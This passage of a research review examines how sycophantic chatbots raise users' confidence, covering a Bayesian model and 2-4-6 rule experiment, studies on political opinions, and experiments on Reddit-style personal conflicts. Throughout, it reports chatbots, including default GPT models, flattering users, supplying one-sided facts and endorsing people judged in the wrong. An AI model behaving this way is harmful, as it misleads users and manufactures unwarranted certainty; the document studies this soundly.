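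An example from a sycophantic chatbot can therefore mislead a rational user more than a positive test of their own. If the user proposes 8-10-12 and learns that it fits, they have no reason to prefer the narrow rule, because both rules predicted that answer. If 8-10-12 instead seems to be a random draw, it favors the narrow rule, by 10 to 1 in the toy case, because that rule makes the draw much more likely.

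The chatbot can cause this error even if it fits only some of its examples to the user's idea. Suppose it does so 80% of the time and draws examples honestly the rest of the time. Each example then has an 18% chance of refuting the narrow rule, so 55% of users who named that rule will see three examples that don't refute it and will be 99.9% sure the rule is right.

### Why average belief does not move

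Batista and Griffiths also proved that, averaged over many users, sycophantic examples leave beliefs unchanged. The proof assumes that users name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, so if they think a hypothesis is 30% likely, they name it 30% of the time. In the proof, *p*(*h*) is the probability that users give to a hypothesis *h* after the initial evidence, and *p*(*d*|*h*) is the probability that an honest source would show example *d* if *h* were true.

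Each user gets an example drawn from the hypothesis they named. Across all users, example *d* therefore turns up with probability

Σ *p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*), summed over all hypotheses

By Bayes' rule, a user who sees *d* changes their belief in *h* to

*p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) / Σ *p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*)

The average belief is the sum, over all possible examples, of this new belief multiplied by the probability that *d* turns up. That probability is also the denominator of the fraction, so the two cancel. This leaves the sum of *p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) over all examples, which equals *p*(*h*) because the probabilities of all the examples that *h* could produce add up to 1.

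In the toy case, half of the users name the narrow rule and see one of its triples, which raises their belief in that rule from 0.5 to 10/11, or about 0.91. The other half name the wide rule. One in ten of them sees a triple that fits both rules and also moves to 0.91, while the rest see a triple that the narrow rule forbids and drop to 0. Altogether, 55% of users end at 10/11 and 45% at 0, so the average belief in the narrow rule stays at 0.55 × 10/11 = 0.5. With an honest source, it would have fallen to 0.09 after one example.

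As examples accumulate, nearly all users become almost certain of the rule they named, whether narrow or wide, but only half of users are right, which is no better than chance. If the source is honest, the true rule gives the examples a higher probability on average than any rival does, so its lead grows with each example and everyone converges on it.

Griffiths and Kalish proved a result of the same form in earlier research on how languages change. *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* shows that when rational learners each learn a language from another learner, the languages converge on whatever the learners assumed at the start. A sycophantic chatbot makes a shorter loop by returning the user's assumption directly to them as apparent evidence.

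The assumption about how users name hypotheses matters a lot. Many people probably always name the idea they find most likely. Suppose that all users think the narrow rule is 60% likely and all name it. One example chosen to fit that rule then raises each user's confidence to 94%, so the average also moves, in this case away from the truth. If the obvious idea were correct, the average would move towards the truth, but the examples would still have given users no good reason to change their confidence. Sycophantic examples may therefore strengthen belief in whichever idea comes to mind first, and in the 2-4-6 task that idea is usually wrong. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* describes a separate model, by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, of how beliefs develop over long conversations.

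### The experiment with 557 people

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a modified version of the 2-4-6 task. They changed the rule to require three even numbers, and had a chatbot, GPT-5.1-Chat, supply the triples instead of the participants. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, stated what they thought the rule was and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The first triple was always 2-4-6, so only the second and third could differ between the five versions of the chatbot.

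| Version | How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even-number sequences | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To satisfy the true rule but break the participant's | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about sequences, but instructions to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To satisfy both the true rule and the participant's | 8.4% |
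| Default | No instructions beyond running the game | 5.9% |

For a participant who thought that the numbers went up by two, the confirming version might show 8-10-12 and the disconfirming version 2-8-14.

Average confidence rose by 9.5 points between the first and third rounds with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random sequences. Participants rated their confidence in the rule they had stated in that round, so some of these changes compare confidence in different rules. Someone who dropped "goes up by two" for a tentative new idea would count as having lost confidence.

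Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot, which showed them only examples that fit their idea, and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming one. This result bears most directly on unwarranted confidence because both groups were still wrong at the end.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of overconfidence. Nobody can lose more confidence than they had at the start, so the random group must have started at about 57% or higher. Everyone had seen only 2-4-6 at that point, so the default group probably started at a similar level and finished at 62% or higher. Only 6% of its members had found the rule, so the default group was probably overconfident by at least 56 points or so. The random group finished at 43% or lower with 29.5% correct, so it was overconfident by at most about 14 points.

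The default group gained only about 5 points, so most of the gap between the two groups came from the random group losing confidence. The sycophantic examples mainly kept people from seeing evidence that would have made them doubt their first guesses. A study that measured only whether confidence rises after a chat would miss most of this effect.

Random sequences led to about twice as many discoveries as sequences chosen to contradict the participant. This may be because a contradicting sequence can rule out the participant's idea without ruling out similar ones. For example, 2-8-14 breaks "goes up by two" but is still increasing and evenly spaced. Wason's students made a similarly small change when they replaced "increasing by two" with "increasing by any constant amount". A random sequence of even numbers may be out of order and unevenly spaced, so it can rule out several wrong ideas at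 once.

The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than praise in whether participants found the rule. Participants who used the agreeable chatbot found it about twice as often as those who used the default chatbot, though the difference was only about six people. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that Steve Rathje and colleagues separated one-sided facts from validation in chats about politics.

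### How well the findings hold up

The evidence about confidence is stronger than the evidence about discovery. Batista and Griffiths predicted that confirming examples would lead to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones. The discovery rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, respectively, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .143), with a margin of error from 14.5 percentage points fewer discoveries to 2.9 points more. Users of the default chatbot made significantly fewer discoveries than users of the disconfirming one (*p* = .043), but only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in just the predicted direction. The two-sided margin of error just includes zero.

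The largest gap in discovery is between random sequences (29.5%) and the default chatbot (5.9%), a ratio of about five to one. Batista and Griffiths had not listed this comparison among their main predictions, but the difference of 23.6 points (margin of error 13 to 34) is far too large to be due to chance. It shows how much better people do with unbiased examples than with the default chatbot's, but not that flattery makes people five times less likely to find the truth.

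Uneven dropout could have exaggerated the gap. In the random group, 16.1% of participants never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People may have given up because the random sequences baffled them, which would leave the more successful participants in the results. But even if 16.1% of the random group also gave no final rule, and none of them would have found the correct one, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%, four times the default group's. If the missing people's confidence had not changed, the average fall in confidence would still be about 48 points.

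A final answer counted as correct only if evenness was its sole requirement, so a participant who moved from "even numbers going up by two" to "even numbers in increasing order" got no credit for coming closer. The discovery rates therefore understate how much people learned, perhaps more in some groups than in others.

Every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one. Gary Marcus, in *Sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, took the study to mean that "essentially anyone who uses a chatbot is at risk", and advised people who want the truth to look elsewhere. That goes well beyond the evidence. People working without a chatbot also tend to collect examples that fit their ideas, as Wason's students did, and a chatbot may be no worse. The chatbots that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured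 the user's side but still raised enough objections to bring people with opposite leanings closer together.

The task is also very different from most of what people discuss with chatbots. Participants spent a median of 5.4 minutes on it, were paid $1.10, and had no personal stake in whether a rule about numbers was correct. Batista and Griffiths point out that the effect could be weaker for political or social beliefs, because people hold those more firmly. It could also be stronger, because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence on such subjects.

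The experiment also tests a milder form of sycophancy than the mathematical model describes. In the model, the chatbot draws on everything that fits the user's idea, whether or not it fits the truth. For a user who thinks that the numbers go up by two, this would include 3-5-7, which the real rule forbids. In the experiment, the confirming chatbot's examples also had to follow the real rule, so it could select examples but not give false ones. A participant who ended up sure of "even numbers going up by two" had too narrow a view of the rule, but every triple that this view allowed did follow the rule. The experiment does not test what happens when a user's idea is plainly false and the chatbot has to invent support for it.

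### Why the default chatbot resembled a sycophant

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved indistinguishably from one instructed to confirm the user's idea. The two did not differ significantly in discovery rate or effect on confidence, and both comparisons passed an equivalence test. However, the test was lenient, because discovery rates counted as equivalent if the margin of error for their difference stayed within 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's rate. The limit for confidence was 11.3 points, about twice the rise that the default chatbot produced. The two versions had broadly similar effects, but one could still have been moderately worse than the other.

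Similar effects also don't show that the default chatbot was adapting its examples to the user. Batista and Griffiths compare what participants concluded, but they don't report how many of the default chatbot's sequences fitted participants' ideas. A model asked to continue a game that begins with 2-4-6 might well produce 8-10-12 regardless of the person's guess. Since "goes up by two" is also the most common guess, such sequences would confirm many people's guesses by coincidence. Hiding participants' guesses from the chatbot would test this. If its sequences fitted those guesses just as often, sycophancy could not be the reason.

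Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible causes. The model may treat a stated hypothesis as a request to verify it. It may have learned during preference training that agreement earns higher ratings. It may also favour examples that continue the conversation coherently.

Language models can also favour fitting examples when there is no user to please. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models take the student's role in a version of the 2-4-6 task, proposing triples to test their own guesses. In all eleven set-ups, the models tried more triples that fitted their current guess than ones that didn't. GPT-4o tried four fitting triples for every one that didn't fit, almost the same ratio as Wason's unsuccessful students. The default chatbot could have carried this habit into choosing examples for someone else.

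Not every model favors examples that fit its current guess, though. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) gave twelve models a similar puzzle with words, in which three animals might all be examples of "vertebrate" but the hidden category was "animal". Models without extended reasoning tested examples that fit their current guess 66% to 82% of the time. GPT-5.2-Chat, the successor to the GPT-5.1-Chat model used in the experiment with people, did so only 27% of the time, and it solved 75% of the puzzles, more than any other model. If GPT-5.1-Chat is similar, the default result is less likely to come from a general preference for fitting examples and more likely to come from the influence of the user's stated idea.

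If the chatbot matches its examples to what the user has said, asking for examples before revealing a guess should produce a fairer selection. If it favours the most typical examples, keeping the guess private will not help, and the user would have to ask for unusual cases or ones that break the pattern. Jhaveri and colleagues found that this kind of prompt can work when models test their own ideas. When they told models to make each new triple an opposite of the last in some respect, the models discovered a larger share of the rules in ten of the eleven set-ups and the same share in the other.

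## Certainty about political and policy opinions

Agreeable chatbots can make people surer of their opinions on issues such as gun control and immigration, even though many people already hold firm views on them. The effects measured so far are small, and one study found no clear difference between sycophantic chatbots and a more critical one.

### Gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare

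*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o.

The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to affirm the participant's perspective, the disagreeable one had instructions to question it, and a third had no special instructions. PsyPost reports that a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. That group's results show how much people's ratings shift just from answering the same questions twice.

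Attitude extremity is how far an opinion lies from the neutral middle of the scale, while attitude certainty is how sure a person is of it. Someone can be completely certain that moderate gun laws are best, or strongly favour a ban and still have doubts about it.

According to Iyer, the sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and extremity by 2.68. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and Rathje and colleagues report that disagreeable chatbots also lowered certainty. A four-point rise on a scale from 0 to 100 is small, but it followed a single short conversation about a subject that Americans have argued over for decades.

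The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The general pattern held across the experiments, but probably not for every issue. Conlon and Schwardmann, summarising the same work, say the explicitly sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots only "sometimes" shifted people's attitudes.

Rathje and colleagues had also expected GPT-4o without special instructions to make attitudes more extreme, but they found no significant effect. Their main result therefore shows how chatbots that researchers had told to take the user's side can affect political opinions, and it is much weaker evidence about ordinary assistants. The work was still a preprint, without peer review, when PsyPost covered it in January 2026.

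### One-sided facts and validation

A sycophantic chatbot can tell people that their political views are reasonable, and it can also give them supporting facts. Rathje and colleagues tested these behaviors separately in their third experiment, with 1,183 people. One sycophantic chatbot backed the participant's opinion with facts, while another validated it without offering any. The disagreeable chatbot also had one version with facts and one without. The researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, so the result doesn't depend on a single company's model.

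When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to the sycophantic version ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked to the disagreeable version. Iyer reports that the two groups did not differ when the chatbots supplied no facts. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts caused the changes in extremity and certainty, and that validation caused the changes in enjoyment.

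Suppose two people support universal healthcare. A chatbot tells the first that this is a thoughtful and compassionate position. It tells the second, without any praise, that the United States spends more per person on health than countries with universal systems and that people in many of those countries live longer, but it leaves out waiting times and taxes. The first person will probably enjoy the conversation more, but the second is more likely to leave it surer of their opinion.

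This fits the sampling model in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, in which evidence chosen to suit a person's idea raises their certainty without bringing them closer to the truth. The model assumes that people think the evidence was selected fairly. Participants in the political experiments seem to have thought so, since they saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

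The gap between the two fact-giving chatbots may have arisen because supportive facts made people more extreme, because opposing facts made them more moderate, or both. The first experiment suggests that both shifts happen to a similar degree, since extremity rose by 2.68 points with the sycophantic chatbot and fell by 2.28 with the disagreeable one.

If the result is right, removing compliments from a chatbot's replies may make it less enjoyable without affecting users' certainty much. To change their certainty, a developer would have to change which facts the chatbot includes. Validation could still matter indirectly, because people are likely to return to a chatbot they enjoy. Across the experiments, people consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones and chose to interact with them.

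### Certainty without an answer key

Opinions cannot be checked against a correct answer, so the rise in certainty is not overconfidence in the strict sense, although the preprint uses that word in its title. The rise may even have been reasonable for some participants, such as any who held a well-supported view for poor reasons and then learned good ones.

Because people were randomly assigned, the groups started with similar opinions on average, and the evidence about gun control in the outside world was the same for all of them. Whether people became more or less certain depended on the instructions researchers had given the chatbot. This supports the more limited conclusion that the changes in certainty followed the chatbot's selection of material, which the researchers had deliberately tilted, rather than any change in the balance of evidence.

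The problem is easier to see with a factual claim behind the opinion, such as the claim that stricter gun laws reduce deaths. Suppose a supporter of gun control thinks this is 70% likely and an opponent thinks it is 30% likely. If a balanced review of the evidence favours the claim by 2 to 1, the supporter should rise to 82% and the opponent to 46%. If it favours the opposite conclusion, both should fall. After separate conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, the supporter might instead move to 74% and the opponent to 26%. Each has learned something and feels better informed, but the evidence as a whole can't favour both of them.

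This argument has limits. People with different background beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence, for instance because they trust different sources. Political opinions also rest partly on questions of value that statistics can't settle, such as how much weight to give personal freedom.

People's ratings of their own qualities are easier to check than their political opinions. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. Because people were randomly assigned to chatbots, the groups must have been about equally intelligent at the start, and a few minutes of talk about politics doesn't make anyone more intelligent. So even without an intelligence test, it's clear that a higher average self-rating after the sycophantic conversations was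 unwarranted.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to each individual, because someone who had underrated their own intelligence may have ended up with a more accurate view of it. To find out whose views of themselves became more accurate, researchers would have to test the traits as well as ask about them.

### Four versions of one chatbot

Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in average confidence when they compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Their 200 US-based participants discussed three statements: that social media companies should have stronger content moderation, that a four-day working week should become the standard, and that governments should ban single-use plastics. Before and after each discussion, participants rated their agreement with the statement and their confidence in their opinion on five-point scales. The discussions were short, averaging 3.4 exchanges.

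Each person was randomly assigned one version for all three topics. The default version had no added instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to point out poor reasoning. The "soft" sycophantic version led with agreement and raised concerns gently, if at all. The "hard" version was told never to say that the user was wrong. Both sycophantic versions were explicitly told to make the user feel confident.

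Naveed and Fain first checked the four versions on standard tests. On the benchmark where the default version agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, the objective version agreed 54.8% of the time and the hard version 89.5%. A neutral score would be 50%. The table gives two other test results, then the results of the discussions with people. Accepting the user's framing means not questioning the assumptions in a message.

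| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Discussions after which opinion was stronger | Discussions after which confidence was lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20.3% | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 50.5% | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Soft | 58.8% | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Hard | 71.6% | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Across all discussions, confidence rose by an average of 0.382 points on the five-point scale. The rise did not differ significantly between the four versions (*p* = .298). People changed their rating of the statement in about 37% of discussions, and this share was also similar across versions.

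The clearest sign of a difference is that confidence fell more often with the objective version than with the default version, with odds about five times higher (odds ratio 5.10, margin of error 1.92 to 13.56). But falls were rare, with about 20 in the objective version's roughly 150 discussions and about 5 in a similar number with the default. A test across all four versions just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of outcomes examined (*p* = .056).

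The hard version also produced more falls in confidence than the default or soft version, although it should have produced the fewest if agreement protected people's confidence. These differences are small and may be due to chance, or some people may become suspicious of a chatbot that agrees with everything. The result gives some support to the idea that a critical assistant makes certain users less sure of themselves, but none to the idea that extra sycophancy makes them surer.

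Participants also liked the critical, "objective" version less. They rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard version, and trusted it less than the default (3.73 against 4.26). The sycophantic versions did no better than the default on these ratings. Because the instructions changed both the chatbot's tone and its willingness to disagree, Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the tone. It is also unclear which of the two lowered participants' confidence.

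In a separate study of 198 people who revised emails with feedback from the same four versions, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts.

### Why the results differ

The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to. If the rise of 4.04 percentage points refers to the full range of the scale, it corresponds to only about 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version, too few to reliably detect a difference of that size.

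A rough calculation shows how large the problem is. Suppose that people's average change in confidence over their three discussions varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which is a guess but a plausible one. For two groups of *n* people each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

0.6 × √(2/*n*)

With 50 people per group, the standard error of the difference is 0.12. A study of that size would detect a true difference of 0.16 only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 220 people per group, and the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues had about 270. The *p*-value of .298 is therefore compatible with an effect as large as the one Rathje and colleagues found, and with no effect.

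Differences between the chatbots probably matter too. Rathje and colleagues compared a chatbot told to support people's views with one told to challenge them, and with a conversation about pets. Naveed and Fain did not test a chatbot that always argued the other side. Their objective chatbot was supposed to disagree only when it found something wrong. A person who wants to ban single-use plastics may say little that an accurate assistant would dispute.

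The default version was also already agreeable, which left less room for the sycophantic versions to differ from it. The largest gap between them appeared in a test where a simulated user kept rejecting the chatbot's answers, which people seldom have reason to do with a chatbot that agrees with them. On the standard tests of agreement, the soft and hard versions agreed least often with political statements, so the contrast may have been weaker than usual in policy discussions.

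An agreeable default doesn't fully explain these results. Average confidence did not differ significantly between the default and objective versions either, although the objective version was much less agreeable. And GPT-4o without special instructions did not make people significantly more extreme about gun control. A high rate of agreement on a benchmark, where the model picks from set answers, may be a poor guide to how one-sided its replies are in conversations about famous controversies, which developers may have trained their models to handle especially carefully.

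The choice of topics could have made the effect of sycophancy look larger or smaller. Abortion and gun control divide Americans along party lines, and a chatbot can easily find facts to support either side. Many people have probably thought less about a four-day working week. Their opinions may be easier to change, but their confidence may also start lower and rise after any reasonable discussion, which would make the effect of sycophancy harder to see. Attitudes on less partisan subjects don't always change, though. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang on self-driving cars in which agreement without flattery increased trust in the AI but left people's attitudes largely unchanged.

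The overall rise of 0.382 points is almost 10% of the scale's range and more than twice the rise in certainty from the sycophantic chatbot in the gun control experiment. But it is hard to interpret because the study had no comparison group that didn't discuss the topics with a chatbot. People may have become more confident because the chatbot agreed with them, because they learned something, or because they spent a few minutes putting their thoughts into words.

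The wording of the question allows for the last of these. Participants rated how confident they were "in your opinion", which could mean how sure they were that the opinion was correct or that it was what they really thought. Explaining a view to anyone can make it clearer without providing any evidence for it. People also changed their rating of the statement in 37% of discussions, so some of the increase is a difference between confidence in one opinion and confidence in another.

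In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who discussed decisions that depend on personal preferences with an ordinary chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations more confident that they had chosen what was best for them than people who decided without a chat. The same chats also brought opposite leanings closer together, so a conversation can make people both surer of their choices and less polarised. Something similar could have happened to people who discussed gun control with GPT-4o in its ordinary form. Their views didn't change in extremity, but they may still have become more certain of them.

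That comparison still can't separate the effects of conversation and agreement, because the chatbot tended to favour the user's side. An experiment could separate them by adding a chatbot that only asks people to explain their views, and another that gives equally strong facts for both sides. If confidence rose as much with the first as with a sycophantic chatbot, putting an opinion into words would be enough to explain the increase. If it rose only with one-sided facts, the explanation that Rathje and colleagues favour would look much stronger.

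## Certainty of being right in personal conflicts

People who have quarrelled with a friend or relative sometimes ask a chatbot whether they were in the wrong. That question has no answer key either, but researchers can ask uninvolved people what they think. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. Two of the experiments used such outside judgments. In all three, participants whose AI supported them rated their own behaviour as more right than those whose AI criticised them.

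Cheng and colleagues registered their plans for all three experiments in advance. A preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) described only two of them, with 1,604 participants. The published article gives the same effect sizes for those two and adds a third, on whether it matters if people think the adviser is human.

### Four dilemmas from Reddit

Two experiments used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked four posts in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had defended them. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. In another, a 15-year-old tells her mother at a birthday dinner that by "Mom" she meant her aunt, "the one who actually raised me".

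Participants imagined they were the author, without knowing the forum's verdict. They read either a reply from GPT-4o that took the author's side or a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to blame the author, using a human commenter's arguments. They then wrote a message to the other person in the story and rated how right or wrong their own behaviour was, from 1 to 7.

### Conflicts from people's own lives

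In the third experiment, participants talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict of their own. They qualified only if they had experienced something very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party or going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. The researchers turned away more than half of the volunteers because they had no such experience. The rest used one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to see the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to see them as the opposite. They instructed both to be polite and empathic.

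| Experiment | Participants | Average rightness after criticism | Average rightness after support | Difference (95% margin of error) | Difference in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit dilemmas, varying tone | 804 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Reddit dilemmas, varying the adviser's label | 801 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
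| Own conflicts, live chat | 800 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The differences come from the published article. The averages are approximate, worked out from the differences and percentage changes that Cheng and colleagues report.

The more participants rated themselves as being in the right, the less willing they were to make amends. In their messages to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after support.

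The rating of rightness isn't quite a measure of confidence. A 5 could mean that someone is fairly sure they were right, or that they are completely sure they were mostly right. In the political experiments, Rathje and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking about opinions and certainty separately. Cheng and colleagues show that the AI's reply changed how right people thought they were. Greater certainty is a natural reading of that change, but they did not measure certainty separately.

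### A supporter compared with a critic

The live chats compared a chatbot that always took the user's side with one that always blamed the user. The gap of about one point could therefore mean that support raised people's opinion of their conduct, that criticism lowered it, or both. Participants rated themselves only after the chat, and no comparison group thought about the conflict without an AI. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot and explain that people often took replies meant to be neutral as implicit approval.

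After support, average ratings were similar in all three experiments, at 5.1 to 5.3. After criticism, they ranged from 3.3 to 4.1. The effect was smaller in the live chats mainly because people who were criticized there rated themselves higher than those criticized in the other experiments. People may defend their own conduct more stubbornly than a fictional character's. The real conflicts may also have been more evenly balanced, since the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones.

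The supportive chatbot behaved much more like an ordinary assistant than the critical one did. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, both endorsed the user's actions about as often as the supportive version did. People who took their quarrels to a popular chatbot in 2025 therefore probably got responses much like the supportive version's. The experiment shows that they would have thought less well of their conduct after talking to a harshly critical chatbot, but not whether the same would have been true if they had talked to no one.

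### Friendly tone and the AI label

To test whether some people accept an AI's support because it sounds like a friend, the researchers wrote each reply to the Reddit dilemmas in a neutral style and in a warm, casual one that opened with phrases like "Hey there". The warm style did not significantly change how right people thought they were, or how much the AI's support affected that belief. The margin of error on the second result runs from −0.51 to 0.38 points, so tone could still matter somewhat, but it can't account for a gap of two points.

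This separates friendliness from the verdict, which Naveed and Fain could not do in their study of policy opinions, but it doesn't separate agreement from validation. Even the neutral supportive reply to the man who announced the pregnancy told him that he was not in the wrong, that he had been thoughtful, and that he should not feel guilty. Either the agreement or the validation could have raised his self-rating.

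The experiment with 801 people tested whether the apparent source of advice matters. Everyone read replies written by an AI, but half thought a person had written them. That half rated the advice 0.64 points out of 7 higher for quality and its supposed human author 1.09 points higher for moral trust. But believing that the advice came from a person made no significant difference to how right participants felt. Similarly, the warning banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered trust in a chatbot without clearly reducing its influence.

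Support also had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that sycophancy is more harmful when the adviser seems objective. But participants rated objectivity after reading the reply, so accepting its verdict may have led them to rate the adviser as more objective.

### Leaving out the other person's side

In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the supportive chatbot's replies in the live chats discussed how the conflict might have looked to the other person. The critical chatbot did this much more often, and it also mentioned the other person more often. GPT-4o labeled the replies, and its labels for perspective matched those of two human judges in 85% and 94% of a sample of 100 replies.

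This omission could raise someone's certainty even if everything the chatbot said was true. Someone who left their brother off a guest list already knows their own reasons, such as a small flat or a tight budget. They may not have considered that he heard about the party from a cousin, or that he had invited them to his. A chatbot that only elaborates on the flat and the budget gives them a fuller case for the side they started with, much like the examples chosen to fit a user's hypothesis about number rules.

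A reply can also mention the other person without giving their side any weight. The supportive reply about the pregnancy said it was normal for the sister-in-law to be upset, but attributed her reaction to emotions being complex and unpredictable. The critical reply said she might be upset because the announcement was early, came three weeks after her miscarriage and took place in her home. People who read the critical reply therefore got arguments as well as a different verdict, and the arguments alone might have changed their minds.

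The analysis was exploratory and doesn't establish that the omission caused the higher ratings. A chatbot told to find the user's actions unreasonable will naturally talk about the person they affected, so the verdict and the omission varied together. A better test would add a chatbot that takes the user's side but also describes the other person's view. If people were less certain after talking to it than to one that takes their side and omits that view, the omission would be at least part of the cause.

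Measured language may make the omission harder to notice. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a university news report on the study, gives the example of someone who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The AI replied that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. Users called the supportive and critical AIs objective at the same rate, and the report infers from this that they could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. That evidence is thin, because the preprint's comparison counts people who mentioned objectivity unprompted in written comments, and only 7% did so after support and 8% after criticism.

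### A crowd's verdict as the standard

For the Reddit dilemmas, the forum's verdict is a proxy for the right answer. The supportive replies moved people away from that verdict, and everyone who read the same dilemma had the same facts. If the forum is right more often than not, support probably made people's judgments of themselves less accurate. But there were only four dilemmas, so one or two mistaken verdicts would weaken this conclusion considerably.

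Forum readers see only the author's account. Most people tell a story in a way that favours themselves, so a verdict that blames the author is probably more reliable than one that clears the author. The verdict still reflects the norms of one mostly American, English-speaking community. In the preprint, the verdict is the judgment in the top comment, which doesn't show how many readers disagreed. The 15-year-old's father and aunt thought she had done nothing wrong. The researchers chose posts on which GPT-4o and the forum disagreed, so the dilemmas may have been closer calls than most.

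*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng objects that highly rated comments may not represent real social life, where people also flatter each other. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that no single human standard fits every role an AI plays. They had used people with no stake in the conflict as their standard because users often see AI as a neutral outsider, and judgments from paid online workers supported the same findings. They left open whether a user's friends would be more lenient than strangers.

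The objection matters most for claims about how much more agreeable AI is than people. Across 11 models tested in 2025, chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, compared with 0% for humans. The human figure is zero only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict, and individual readers must sometimes have sided with the poster.

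The 51% figure limits how much an AI's support should count. If the forum's verdicts are correct, these chatbots supported about 51% of the people who were in the wrong. Even if they supported everyone who was in the right, the likelihood ratio of their support would be only 1/0.51, or about 2. Someone who is 50% sure of being in the right should therefore become no more than about 66% sure when such a chatbot agrees.

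The live chats lack even this standard, and some of the conflicts may have no correct answer. But because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the two groups had probably behaved about equally well in their conflicts, so their average ratings of 4.1 and 5.1 can't both be accurate. The data don't show which is closer to the truth.

### Reassurance and undue self-blame

Some people blame themselves too much. Someone who kept a party small for good reasons may feel guilty for months, and a chatbot that takes their side could give them a fairer view of what they did. In that case, a higher self-rating and less willingness to apologise would both be improvements.

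The experiments can't distinguish this kind of correction from unwarranted certainty. The forum's users had blamed the author in all four Reddit dilemmas, so by that standard any self-blame was deserved. Some participants in the live chats may well have been too hard on themselves, but the researchers could not identify them. The critical chatbot was also instructed to condemn people whatever they had done, so part of the one-point gap may come from people it made feel worse about themselves than they should have.

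Researchers could distinguish a chatbot that supports everyone from a discerning adviser by adding dilemmas in which the crowd had judged the author not at fault. Suppose people start with an average self-rating of 4 in both kinds of dilemma. The chatbot might raise both averages to 5, while the adviser might raise the average to 5 among those the crowd had judged not at fault and lower it to 3 among those it had blamed. People who had blamed themselves unduly would get the same relief from either, so reassurance can help them without being given to everyone.

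## Confidence in wrong answers that an AI confirms

Unlike most quarrels, questions about faulty computer code or a tissue sample have known answers, so researchers can check whether people became more confident in a right answer or a wrong one.

### Four combinations of user and AI

In a doctoral thesis on doctors who use AI, Rikard Rosenbacke (2025) named three errors that can occur when an AI agrees or disagrees with a doctor's first diagnosis. In a false confirmation error, the AI agrees with a wrong diagnosis. In a true conflict error, a doctor with a wrong diagnosis ignores the AI's correct one. In a false conflict error, the AI's wrong advice leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

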